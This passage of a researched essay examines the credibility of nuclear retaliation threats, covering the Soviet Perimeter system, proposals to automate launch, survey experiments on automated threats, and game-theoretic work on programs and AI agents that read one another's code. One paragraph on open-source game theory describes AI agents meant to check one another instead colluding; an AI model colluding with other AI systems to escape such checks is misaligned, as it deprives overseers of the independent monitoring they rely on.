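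But people are often wrong about how they would behave. Kroon gives the example of someone who watches a violent film and feels braver than they would be in real life. He thinks this is a serious problem for threats on behalf of an ally, because anger about an ally's losses may not last once a leader has to act. He expects anger to be a better guide when a leader's own country is the victim.

On Kroon's theory, a leader who is attacked despite her threat will not retaliate if she remains fully rational. If the anger she imagined overcomes her, she will retaliate, and will turn out to have been less than fully rational. Kroon calls this bad luck, since a twin with the same character whose threat succeeded would never be tested and would count as fully rational. He says "so much the worse for the agent" in answer to Farrell's point about undiminished commitments.

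Kroon gives a believable description of how a decent and clear-headed person might make a nuclear threat, but he does not give her a reason to carry it out. The enemy's only reason to fear retaliation is that her rationality may fail, so her threat closely resembles Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance. Kroon notes the resemblance but stresses that his leader plans her threat in a way that Schelling's does not. In the two-move game, she would deter an attacker who thought she had more than a 1 per cent chance of losing her self-control. It is less clear that she is fully rational, since she has deliberately made it easier for herself to do something she considers senseless.

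### Threats that need no reasoning

In *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996), Brian Skyrms dropped the assumption that players deliberate rationally. He studied populations in which successful strategies become more common, and asked whether strategies that break Selten's requirement would die out. One of his main examples was the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Refusing a small offer is retaliation that costs the responder money, so a rational proposer should not expect it. Yet in some of Skyrms's models, players who would refuse unfair offers survived.

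The two-move game can illustrate this with a large population of attackers and another of defenders, who meet in pairs and tend to copy whichever move has done best. If 5 per cent of the defenders retaliate, an attack brings 10 − 1,010 × 0.05 = −40.5 on average, so attacking becomes rarer. Retaliators lose 50 more than other defenders each time someone attacks them, so they become rarer too, but they lose nothing when nobody attacks. The threat can therefore survive if retaliators still make up more than 1 per cent of defenders when attacks have almost stopped.

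This is a mathematical result about possible populations, and it depends on where they start. If there are too few retaliators at the start, attacking is advantageous and retaliators die out. If new attackers keep appearing by chance, retaliators keep declining relative to defenders who don't retaliate. There are also few nuclear-armed states, and they have not had a series of nuclear wars whose winners they could copy. The model may help explain why people are disposed to retaliate, but it does not show that retaliation is a good choice for anyone who reconsiders it.

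The economist Robert Frank argued that anger is a disposition of this kind. His *Passions within Reason* (1988) describes a man who owns a $200 briefcase that a thief wants. To get it back and have the thief punished, he would have to spend a day in court and lose $300 in earnings. A purely self-interested owner would let the matter drop, and a thief who knew this could safely take the briefcase. An owner known for his temper would go to court anyway, against his material interest, so his briefcase is less likely to be stolen in the first place.

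Frank drew on experiments with the ultimatum game, in which people often turned down small offers and got nothing. He also reported an experiment in which strangers who had talked for half an hour predicted better than chance who would cooperate in a single round of a prisoner's dilemma. The second result matters to his theory because a hot temper deters only people who can detect it. But the players were predicting cooperation, they had met face to face and the sums were small. Governments have to judge foreign leaders from much further away, and a leader's anger has to persist despite advisers, procedures and the knowledge that millions will die.

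Kroon questions whether this kind of anger is irrational even in the particular case, except by a narrow standard of self-interest. If going to court leaves the owner of the briefcase $100 worse off, but punishing the thief is worth more than that to him, he is getting what he wants.

Rose McDermott, Anthony Lopez and Peter Hatemi applied this idea to nuclear weapons in their 2017 essay *'Blunt Not the Heart, Enrage It'*. A commitment adopted only to deter an attack loses its purpose once the attack comes, but the attack also provokes a wish for revenge, which could move a leader to retaliate even with no future left to protect. The essay's evidence, from primates and small human groups, does not show how many leaders would give the order, or whether they would still want revenge when most of the people it killed had done nothing to them.

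### Three agents after the same attack

Anger, resolve and machinery can all lead to the same launch, but they make the agent behave differently in other circumstances.

An agent that still has a reason to retaliate does not need its earlier commitment. It may want revenge, expect to destroy weapons the enemy has not yet fired, or want a reputation for firmness in later disputes. The payoffs of the two-move game leave out these reasons. If the agent learns that no attack took place, it no longer has a reason to retaliate.

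An agent that cannot reconsider, such as an automatic device or a crew too well drilled to stop and think, retaliates whether or not it has a reason to. Warren Quinn argued in 1985 that the principle that would permit people to protect themselves with automatic retaliation also permits them to make and carry out ordinary threats. Farrell rejected this inference in *The Justification of Deterrent Violence*. He argued that installing such a device is importantly different from making an ordinary threat, because the person who installs it deliberately gives up the decision whether to retaliate, while the person who makes a threat must still decide whether to carry it out. The devices he discusses harm only wrongdoers, so even a sound argument for them would not justify automatic attacks on cities.

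An agent that reconsiders and finds no reason to retaliate will stop. Bratman's account and Gauthier's revised test both lead to this result in the two-move game, unless the gains from a wider policy were large enough. Such an agent can still deter, but only because the attacker may mistake it for one that would retaliate. If an attacker sees a 3 per cent chance of facing a vengeful leader, a 1 per cent chance of a crew that will fire regardless and a 96 per cent chance of someone who will stop, the chance of retaliation is 4 per cent. That is enough to deter if the threshold is 1 per cent, but far too low if the threshold is one third.

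If a warning of attack is false, a vengeful leader will hold back if she finds out in time, but a crew that cannot reconsider will fire anyway.

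## Automatic retaliation, from Perimeter to the survey experiments of 2023–2024

The Soviet Union came closer than any other state to building a deterrent that would retaliate without anyone reconsidering. In the late 1970s, its leaders began to fear decapitation, a surprise attack that would kill them before they could order a response. In a 2009 interview with Daily Kos, the journalist David Hoffman dated this fear to the dispute over new missiles in Europe, when the Soviet Union had deployed its SS-20s and NATO was preparing to deploy Pershing IIs. The Pershings could not reach most Soviet missiles. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a Pentagon study based on interviews, records that Vitalii Kataev, a former Central Committee official, concluded that the Pershings' only possible targets were the leaders in Moscow.

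Soviet engineers built Perimeter, better known as Dead Hand, to deliver the order to retaliate after the people authorized to give it had died.

### How Perimeter worked

The first detailed public account came from Bruce Blair, a former launch officer for American Minuteman missiles. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, drew on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system. Together with later descriptions, his account gives roughly this sequence:

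1. In a crisis, the General Staff switches the system on with a message that contains part of the code for unlocking the missiles.
2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as light, radiation, ground shocks and changes in air pressure.
3. If they find them, the system checks whether it can still communicate with the General Staff.
4. If it cannot, launch authority passes to the officers on duty in a protected bunker.
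5. If they go ahead, command rockets fly over the missile fields for about 30 minutes and transmit the launch order directly to the missiles.

A working line to the General Staff stops the process. In IEEE Spectrum's account, *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, the system shuts down if the line stays open and 15 minutes to an hour pass with no further sign of attack.

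Accounts differ on what the people in the bunker do. Blair described a small team that carries out certain mechanical procedures, with everything else automatic. According to IEEE Spectrum, the person on duty has to decide, and might be a minister sent in during the crisis or a 25-year-old junior officer. If that person really decides, they have no better reason to retaliate than the leaders they have replaced, and Perimeter would guarantee only the ability to retaliate. According to a Kirkus review of Hoffman's book, Soviet commanders worried that human operators might have pangs of conscience, and they tried to push through a computerised design.

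### What former officers dispute

On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles launched 40 minutes apart in what seemed an unremarkable test. Blair identified the first as a command rocket. It relayed a launch order to the second, an SS-18 in Kazakhstan, which then flew to a test area in Kamchatka. The test is good evidence that the rockets worked, but much weaker evidence that sensors could trigger them, because there were no nuclear explosions to detect.

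The men who worked on the system contradict one another about the sensors. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, told Hines in December 1992 that a combination of light, radioactivity and pressure would launch the command rockets without anyone pushing a button. When Hines asked about earthquakes, Korobushin replied that the system was not on and was for use only in a crisis. He also said that the system would have made Presidential Directive 59, which emphasized targeting Soviet leaders, futile.

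Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, told a different story nine months later. He said he and his subordinates had designed the sensors and two senior officials had approved them, but that Marshal Akhromeev, the Chief of the General Staff, had rejected the design on Korobushin's advice. In the record kept by Hines and colleagues, the trigger "was never realized". General Danilevich, who described Brezhnev's exercise with the button, also said that the Soviet Union had stopped developing such systems because they were too dangerous and unreliable. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, note that several others said the automatic trigger was deployed, to be activated only in crises.

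If Surikov was right, Korobushin told the Americans about an automatic trigger that he had himself persuaded his superiors to reject. He may have been describing a design that never entered service, or he may have seen some advantage in letting a former enemy believe in it. The records of both interviews are also summaries written from notes. There is strong evidence for command rockets that officers could launch manually, but it is uncertain whether a fully automatic mode ever existed. According to The Independent, other specialists thought Blair's account unlikely but not impossible when it appeared. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, finds that in most accounts launch authority passes to local commanders, so people remain part of the launch process.

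Russian officials have said little about how much of Perimeter is automatic. General Sergei Karakayev, the commander of the missile forces, told the newspaper Komsomolskaya Pravda in 2011 that the system existed and was on combat duty, but he did not address that question. Nor did the former president Dmitry Medvedev when he alluded to the Dead Hand in July 2025 during an online quarrel with Donald Trump, who announced the next day that he was repositioning two nuclear submarines.

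### Why keep it secret?

The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so the system could not deter an enemy. Kubrick had satirised this flaw in *Dr. Strangelove*. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on Perimeter, later called the secrecy "utter stupidity" for this reason, according to West Hawaii Today (2012).

Yarynich also described a purpose that did not require publicity. In a *Wired* account that WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes, he and another Soviet veteran, Zheleznyakov, said that Perimeter was meant to restrain the Soviet Union's own leaders. Korobushin told Hines that the Soviet command did not regard an attack as confirmed until about 14 minutes before the first warhead would land. A leader who expected to lose his forces or his own life might launch in those minutes, on a warning that could be false. If he knew that others could retaliate after his death, he could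 switch Perimeter on and wait, and a false alarm would pass without a launch.

This effect depends only on what Soviet leaders believed, so secrecy did not weaken it. But the people who made this case had helped build the system and had reason to present it favorably. Blair thought the risk of an accidental launch was impossible to know but clearly rose in a crisis, when the General Staff would activate the system.

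### A proposal for an American Dead Hand

In August 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed that the United States build its own version, in a War on the Rocks article called "America Needs a 'Dead Hand'". They argued that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones were reducing the time a president would have to respond to a first strike. They said an automated system would help ensure retaliation even if an attack crippled American command and communications.

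By most accounts, Perimeter waits for explosions and a loss of communications. A system meant to compensate for shorter warning times would probably have to act earlier, on the warning itself, when the risk of error is greater.

The proposal found little support. General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said the following month that nuclear command and control was the one area where he hesitated to use AI. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) lists several dangers of automating a launch. Hackers could attack the system, or it could act too fast for anyone to correct a mistake. A system based on machine learning would be hard to interpret and would have to learn from simulations, since there are almost no data on nuclear war. Keeping an officer to check the system might not help much if he trusted it more than his own judgement,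 a tendency called automation bias.

Lowther and McGiffin's argument is also weaker for the United States than it would be for a state with a small arsenal that an enemy might destroy in a single attack. Horowitz argues that states are less likely to take dangerous risks with AI the more confident they are that they could retaliate after a nuclear attack. American missile submarines at sea can survive an attack on the country's command posts. The remaining problem is who would order them to fire, and governments have handled this by delegating authority to people. Blair reported that American commanders could order retaliation when they had lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil, which are nearly the same conditions as Perimeter's.

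### What Petrov's discretion was worth

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system Oko signalled an incoming American nuclear attack. The officer on watch, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction to his superiors. He later explained that a real first strike was unlikely to consist of only the five missiles on his screen.

It is hard to establish that Petrov prevented a nuclear war, though people often credit him with it. According to Korobushin, ground radar had to confirm an attack, and it would have found nothing. Perimeter would not have fired either, since nothing had exploded. But a system that launched automatically on the satellites' warning would have started a war that night.

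A short calculation can weigh this danger against the gain in deterrence. Let d be the amount by which automation reduces the yearly chance of a deliberate attack, and f the yearly chance of a false alarm serious enough to trigger a launch. Let c be the share of such alarms that a human officer would catch. If every nuclear war is equally bad, automation is worthwhile only if

d > c × f.

Suppose automation halves the yearly chance of attack from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, so that d is 0.0005. If the yearly chance of a serious false alarm is 1 in 100, and officers would catch 95 per cent of them, c × f is 0.0095. Automation then causes 19 wars for each one it prevents. It would prevent more wars than it causes only if serious false alarms happened less than once in about 1,900 years. The two American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 and the one Petrov faced came within four years, although from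 different countries' systems.

The gain d may also be much smaller than this example assumes, because automation adds deterrence only against an attacker that the chance of human retaliation would not already deter, such as one that has a great deal to gain or is nearly sure that the survivors will hold back.

Perimeter's several conditions make a false launch much less likely. Suppose the General Staff activates it in one year out of ten, the sensors have a 1 per cent chance of a false reading during that time, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the connection to Moscow has also failed. The yearly chance that a false alarm reaches the bunker is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. If the officer there refuses to launch half the time, the yearly chance of a false launch is 1 in 20,000, while an attacker still faces about a 50 per cent chance of retaliation. These figures assume that the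 failures are independent, which they might not be. For example, one accidental nuclear explosion near Moscow could both set off the sensors and cut the connection.

### Requiring several people to agree

*Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (Aambø, 2026) studies an imaginary coalition of states that jointly own a deterrent and vote on whether to use it. The attacker's threshold is the same as in the two-move game. The coalition faces a trade-off between a high chance of retaliating after a real attack and a low chance of retaliating by mistake. An officer who has to confirm a machine's warning is in effect a second voter.

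In one of Aambø's cases, each of four members has an 85 per cent chance of voting to retaliate after a real attack and a 5 per cent chance if there has been no attack. The table shows the results if each member votes independently.

| Votes needed | Chance of retaliating after a real attack | Chance of retaliating by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 99.9% | 18.5% |
| 2 of 4 | 98.8% | 1.4% |
| 3 of 4 | 89.0% | 0.05% |
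| 4 of 4 | 52.2% | 0.0006% |

Aambø recommends requiring two votes, because this usually gives the largest difference between the probability of retaliating after a real attack and after a false one. Across 13 sets of assumptions, the rule leads to retaliation on average after 92 per cent of real attacks and 12 per cent of false ones.

That criterion treats a percentage point of lost retaliation and one of mistaken retaliation as equally bad, which seems wrong for nuclear weapons. Under unanimity, the coalition in the table would retaliate after about half of real attacks, enough to deter even an attacker whose threshold is one third, and would almost never fire by mistake. Unanimity works less well for an irresolute coalition. If each member's chances are 60 and 20 per cent, all four vote to retaliate after only 13 per cent of real attacks, which would deter the attacker in the two-move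 game but not the more ambitious one.

Aambø acknowledges that real allies would not vote independently, because they share intelligence and influence one another. If all four relied on the same faulty satellite, requiring more votes would give little protection. An officer who sees only what the computer shows him also adds little protection.

### Testing automated threats on British respondents

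These calculations assume that automation makes a threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this assumption in three preregistered experiments. Respondents read about a Russian invasion of Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the scenario, Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops there. In one version, Putin decides whether to launch. In the other, an artificial intelligence system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect such an attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that he has given the order.

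The first experiment, in September 2023, used 800 members of the British public, each of whom read one version. Automation raised the average perceived chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons by 12.3 percentage points, and the perceived chance that it would do so by accident by more than 13 points. It also made respondents more willing to back down, with 20 per cent strongly opposed to crossing Putin's line under the automated threat, compared with 10.9 per cent under the other. Even so, between 42 and 47 per cent supported crossing it.

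The automated version had stated that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz worried that this wording was too strong and removed it for a second experiment in February 2024, with about 1,060 people. The automated threat was again more believable, but this time its effect on willingness to back down was not statistically significant.

The third experiment, in October 2024, surveyed 117 members of Parliament. Because there were so few, each read both versions, in random order. They were about nine points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated. But they did not find the automated threat more believable, and put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39 per cent in both cases. They did not expect more accidents either.

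Puzzlingly, automation made the MPs more cautious without making them think nuclear use more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for the automated system, and backed down to avoid the worst outcome. Alternatively, the MPs may have thought that an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse to offer voters for backing down. If so, automation can help a threat succeed by making it less embarrassing to give in, even without making the threat more credible. With one small sample, the difference could also be partly chance.

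The estimate of 39 per cent is hard to reconcile with the simple theory of deterrence. Someone who believed it and still wanted to cross the line would have to value defending Estonia at more than 64 per cent of the loss from a nuclear strike, since 0.39/0.61 is about 0.64. Some respondents may hold that view. Others probably thought Putin was bluffing, and Schwartz and Horowitz found that those who believed the threat less were more willing to defy it. People may also give a percentage in a survey without being prepared to act on it.

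In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), a later article for a general audience, Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects "meaningful but modest". They also discuss how hard it would be for a real government to convince an enemy that it has such a system, since it would be unlikely to reveal the source code and might be tempted to bluff. The experiments removed this difficulty by having intelligence agencies confirm the system.

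The experiments do not directly test the problem of pointless retaliation. In their scenario, Russia threatens to use nuclear weapons first, to protect an invasion, and Putin would have an intact country to lose if he carried out the threat. A machine should have its greatest advantage over a human in this situation, because the human has such strong reasons to back out. After a devastating first strike, people already expect survivors to be angry and to have less to lose, so automation might add less than 12 points. The experiments also measured what respondents believed and said they would support, not what a government would do in a crisis.

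### Promises to keep humans in control

Four of the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises have made some public commitment against automating nuclear decisions. France, Britain and the United States did so in a 2022 working paper for a conference on the treaty. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not artificial intelligence, should control nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that Russia, which has the best-known history of partial automation, has made no such pledge.

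These commitments are loose. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, observes that governments have not agreed on definitions, rules or ways of holding one another to account. A pledge that a human will authorise any launch might even permit Perimeter, if the officer in the bunker really has a choice. It might also permit a system that gives an officer two minutes to approve a computer's recommendation. Kimball wants the major nuclear powers to commit formally to effective human control and report regularly on how they use AI in nuclear operations. Schwartz and Horowitz propose a legally binding ban on automated launch, although they concede that verifying it might be impossible.

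A state whose forces can survive a first strike gives up little by making such a pledge, because in the two-move game even a small chance that someone will choose to retaliate is enough to deter an attack. The pledge does conflict with Schelling's advice to leave as little room as possible for discretion, so it looks like a mistake to a strategist who wants maximum credibility.

The pledge of human control is a greater disadvantage when a state wants to use nuclear threats for conquest or to defend an ally, because its leaders would then have much more to lose by carrying them out. A government that has made the pledge can hardly announce during a crisis that a computer is now in charge without admitting that it has broken its word. Russia has kept open the option of making such an announcement.

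## Deterrent threats by artificial agents in theory, 2004–2026

Schwartz and Horowitz doubted that a government would reveal the source code of an automated deterrent. Game theorists have studied what would happen if it did, using models in which each player leaves its decision to a program and the programs can examine one another before they act. An attacker could then read the rule for retaliating instead of guessing whether a leader would be angry or rational after a first strike.

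### Programs that read one another

The idea that players may gain by making their moves depend on their opponents' moves goes back at least to Schelling's 1956 essay, according to *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021). In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) gave the idea a new form, using John von Neumann's point from the 1940s that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that another program can read.

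Tennenholtz considered a prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program. One such program cooperates if the two texts are identical and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both cooperate. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most the payoff from mutual defection, so neither gains by switching. Tennenholtz called a pair of programs with this property a program equilibrium.

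Tennenholtz then extended the result to other games. Each program contains an agreed action and a punishment for any player whose program differs from the agreed one. The punishment holds that player to the lowest payoff the others can force on it. He proved that any outcome can be a program equilibrium as long as every player gets at least that minimum. Similar theorems already existed for games that the same players play repeatedly, where the punishment comes in later rounds. Programs make such punishment possible in a game played only once, and an all-out nuclear war is in effect such a game.

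The program punishes even when doing so hurts the punisher. Suppose that in the two-move game the defender submits a program that retaliates if attacked, and the attacker submits one that attacks only if it finds no such rule in the defender's program. The attacker doesn't attack, and both get 0. If the attacker switched to a program that always attacks, it would get −1,000. If the defender deleted its rule, it would also get −1,000, because the attacker's program would find no rule and attack. In the original game, the defender got 0 whether or not it planned to retaliate, so it lost nothing by dropping the plan. Here the attacker's program checks for the rule, so the defender has a reason to keep it. Selten's objection doesn't apply either, because nobody makes a decision after the strike.

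But while readable code can make a threat credible, it does not determine which side's threat succeeds. The same theorem also allows much worse outcomes for the defender. If the attacker submits a program that attacks regardless of the code it reads, the defender's best reply is to hold back. This is also an equilibrium, worth +10 to the attacker and −1,000 to the defender. The theorem allows mixtures of the two outcomes as well, such as an attack that depends on a coin toss, which is worth +5 to the attacker and −500 to the defender.

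Comparing programs by their source code is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that, under this method, a program written in C++ would defect against one written in Python. A deterrent that relied on such comparisons might punish a rival for a harmless software update.

One alternative is a program that searches for a proof, up to a certain length, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. Critch and colleagues proved in 2022 that two copies of this program cooperate if the permitted proofs are long enough, even though the condition seems circular, since each copy needs a proof that the other will cooperate. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, who describe this result in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), have since put the theory into Lean,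 a language in which a computer can check proofs.

In *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), Oesterheld used simulation instead. With a small probability, his program simply cooperates. Otherwise, it simulates what its opponent would do against it and does the same. The small chance of cooperating immediately stops two such programs from simulating each other forever. If that chance is 5 per cent, the chain of simulations ends after 20 steps on average. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) notes that this method is easy to implement and works against programs that are hard to interpret.

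In practice, an agent would usually know much less about its opponent than these models assume. It might be able to question the other system without seeing inside it, or know only that both came from the same family of models. Duclaux and colleagues therefore gave each program a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's full code. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, greater transparency increased both the cooperation that could last in equilibrium and the cooperation that emerged when successful programs multiplied, as in Skyrms's models of evolution. They regard this as a danger, because the cooperation represents collusion between AI agents that are supposed to check one another. They did not test threats of retaliation, but a simple calculation shows how much partial transparency a threat needs.

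### How accurately the attacker has to read

Suppose that the attacker reads the defender's policy correctly with probability q, and attacks only when it reads "no retaliation". If the defender's policy is to retaliate, an attack comes only when the attacker misreads it, which happens with probability 1 − q, and the defender then loses 1,050. If its policy is to hold back, an attack comes whenever the attacker reads it correctly, and the defender loses 1,000. Retaliating is the better policy when

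1,050 × (1 − q) < 1,000 × q,

which means that q has to exceed 1,050/2,050, or about 51 per cent. An attacker that guessed by tossing a coin would be right half the time, so it needs hardly any skill. At 90 per cent accuracy, the expected loss is 105 under a policy of retaliation and 900 under a policy of restraint.

The required accuracy rises when retaliating adds more to the defender's loss. The table applies the same formula to some earlier examples. Its second row assumes that the defender cares about the foreign victims of its retaliation as much as about its own people, and that their deaths count for another 1,000.

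| Case | Loss from holding back | Loss from retaliating | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-move game | 1,000 | 1,050 | 51% |
| Two-move game, counting foreign victims | 1,000 | 2,050 | 67% |
| Attack on missile silos, as in Nitze's scenario | 150 | 1,000 | 87% |
| Attack on an ally | 100 | 1,000 | 91% |

A defender that cared morally about foreigners could therefore still favour a policy of retaliation if the attacker could read that policy accurately enough. The policy would then require the defender to kill foreigners whenever the attacker made a mistake.

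These thresholds assume that the attacker acts on whatever it reads, which a careful attacker would not do. In the two-move game, it should attack only if it is about 99 per cent sure that the defender will hold back. If it starts out thinking that the two policies are equally likely, then after reading "no retaliation" there is still a probability of 1 − q that the defender will retaliate, so it will attack only if q is above about 99 per cent. An attacker that reads less accurately than this will not attack, whichever policy it reads, and the defender can hold back without inviting an attack.

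A policy of retaliation is therefore most useful against an attacker that reads the defender extremely well, is reckless or has a lot to gain. The attacker that values success at 500 has reason to act on a reading of "no retaliation" once q exceeds two thirds. Bundy's existential deterrence is enough against a cautious attacker with poor information, and nobody has to be willing to carry out a pointless second strike.

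### Choosing a policy after the attack

An agent that deliberates after an attack needs a reason to retaliate, unlike a program that nobody can change. If the agent weighs only the consequences of its act, as causal decision theory recommends, it will not retaliate, because retaliating yields −1,050 and holding back yields −1,000. An attacker that predicts the agent's choice with 99 per cent accuracy will nearly always attack, so the agent's expected loss is 990.

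*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) is a paper by Yudkowsky and Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. They propose that an agent should ask which output of its decision procedure would lead to the best outcome, instead of which physical act would. They compare an agent and an accurate predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both give the same answer to 6,288 + 1,048, although neither affects the other. Someone who imagines one working calculator giving a different answer should imagine the other doing so too. Similarly, an agent that imagines choosing differently should imagine that the predictor expected it to.

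Yudkowsky and Soares's version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes resembles the defender's position after a strike. Box A contains $1,000. A predictor has put $1 million in box B only if it expected the agent, on seeing the money, to take only box B. The agent sees that box B is full and could take both boxes for $1,001,000, but they think it should still take only box B. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, agents disposed to take only box B can expect about $990,000, compared with about $11,000 for agents disposed to take both.

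The defender, too, can see the result of a prediction it can no longer change. If it applies this reasoning to the two-move game, and the attacker's predictions are 99 per cent accurate, it expects to lose 10.5 under a policy of retaliating and 990 under a policy of holding back. It therefore retaliates after an attack, even though doing so loses a further 50. McClennen's resolute chooser would retaliate because she had adopted a plan to do so, but a functional agent doesn't need an earlier plan. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that such agents don't need binding precommitments because they can adopt the best predisposition "on the fly".

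Levinstein and Soares (2020) defended the theory in a philosophy journal, in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, and explained that it generalises the updateless decision theory that Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An updateless agent chooses a response to each thing it might observe, and judges those responses by the probabilities it assigned before observing anything. In the two-move game, it still treats an attack as a 1 per cent risk after the missiles have landed.

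Levinstein and Soares list Gauthier's 1994 paper among the related ideas, although by then Gauthier had stopped defending the execution of failed threats.

### The bomb in the box

The philosopher William MacAskill objected to this kind of reasoning in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. In his main example, an agent must choose between two boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it, and the right one is empty and costs $100. A long-dead predictor, which errs only once in a trillion trillion cases, put the bomb there because it expected her to take the box on the right. MacAskill argues that functional decision theory tells her to take the box with the bomb, since agents with that policy almost always find no bomb in the left box and save $100.

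He considers this absurd because people who know exactly what each option will bring should choose the better one, whatever a predictor expected. A functional defender that retaliates in the two-move game also breaks this rule.

Abram Demski replied that a decision problem should include an account of how agents get into it. One can then judge each policy by its expected result before anyone has seen the boxes, and taking the left box is the best policy by that standard. This explains why someone might want to have the policy, but it is less persuasive as advice to the rare person who is looking at the bomb. That person harms only herself, whereas a defender that follows its policy and retaliates after a mistaken attack kills millions of other people.

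Wolfgang Schwarz, another philosopher, made a similar objection in *On Functional Decision Theory*, based on his referee report for a journal. He imagines someone who faces ruin unless she pays a blackmailer $1 once. Under functional decision theory, she should refuse, because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz replies that she is already being blackmailed: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He admits that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises. Each side can also claim that its agents do better. Defenders that hold back after a first strike lose 50 less than those that retaliate, but defenders that would retaliate suffer far fewer strikes.

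MacAskill and Schwarz both allow that an agent may benefit from being disposed to retaliate or refuse. MacAskill would call the disposition rational and the act irrational, which is close to what Lewis told Gauthier. The dispute over artificial agents therefore repeats the older one over nuclear deterrence, except that a predictor takes the place of Soviet intelligence.

Functional decision theory also has technical problems. To compare policies, an agent that follows it has to suppose that a mathematical function gives an output it does not give. Schwarz points out that nobody has a good model of how to reason from an impossible supposition, and Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that this is an open problem. MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about whether two machines run the same procedure. For example, a foreign calculator that puts a minus sign in front of every positive answer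 may be computing a different function, or the sign may mean "positive" there.

MacAskill's point about how predictors work may matter more for deterrence. Someone could predict a choice without modelling the agent's reasoning, for example by knowing that Scots tend to choose one way and the English the other. He argues that functional decision theory would then treat the prediction as a mere statistical correlation and recommend the same choice as causal decision theory. Intelligence analysts who forecast a president's behaviour from his biography seem to be predictors of this kind. If MacAskill is right, functional decision theory would recommend retaliation to an artificial agent whose code the enemy had studied, but perhaps not to the president.

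Schwarz suggests a simpler way to get the same behaviour: an engineer could build an agent that weighs only the consequences of its acts but desires revenge. This would be a purpose-built version of the vengeful machines and altered future selves that Kavka discussed in 1978, and it requires no impossible suppositions. But the engineer would have to decide how vengeful to make it. Nitze's scenario requires a much stronger desire for revenge than the two-move game, and few governments would want to give weapons to a machine with such a strong desire.

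### Extortion and commitment races

An aggressor can also use methods that make commitments credible. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, call the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use". A commitment to delete private data can make an AI system more trustworthy, but ransomware also works better if the hacker can guarantee that the victim's files will be restored after payment. They warn that credible threats with complicated conditions could make coercion with AI-controlled weapons more common.

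Yudkowsky and Soares claim that agents following functional decision theory resist extortion, but this depends on how accurately the extortionist predicts them. Suppose the extortionist demands 100, threatens 1,000 worth of damage, and threatens only agents it expects to pay. If it predicts correctly with probability q and carries out its threat when refused, an agent that pays loses 100 with probability q, and an agent that refuses loses 1,000 with probability 1 − q. Refusing is the better policy if 1,000 × (1 − q) is less than 100 × q, which requires q to be above about 91 per cent.

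The extortionist can get around this by not reading its victims. If its program threatens everybody and always carries out the threat, refusing no longer prevents anything, and the victim loses 1,000 by refusing and 100 by paying. Each side therefore wants to commit without reading the other, and wants the other to read that commitment and adapt to it.

Hammond and colleagues describe the possible result as a "commitment race", a term they credit to Daniel Kokotajlo (2019). An agent that commits early can force later ones to accept its terms, so it has a reason to commit before it has learned much about the others or thought carefully about the commitment. Schelling's bargainers, who posted binding offers too early, had the same problem, as did the two governments rushing to build Kahn's Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine. Software could speed up the race, since changing a rule takes much less time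 than building a bomb.

Agents can end up carrying out their threats even when neither is aggressive. Suppose two agents have to divide 100 and, to avoid being exploited, each has committed to punishing anyone who denies it a fair share. One thinks its fair share is 55, and the other thinks its own is 50. Their claims add up to 105, so both carry out the punishment.

One proposed remedy is to refuse an excessive demand only often enough to make it unprofitable. The second agent could accept a demand for 55 with a probability just below 50/55, or about 91 per cent. The first agent would then average slightly less than 50, so it would do better to ask for 50. If it sincerely believes 55 is fair and insists on it, the talks break down about 9 per cent of the time instead of always. That risk may be acceptable in a trade negotiation, but a 9 per cent chance of nuclear war is far more than most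 disputes justify.

There is no agreed solution to commitment races. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), an online essay in which ASI means artificial superintelligence, proposed that agents avoid simulating one another until they have made their own commitments. Its author later reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The remaining claim is that the method could keep a small overlap between two sides' commitments from causing disaster.

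### Whether trained systems fit the models

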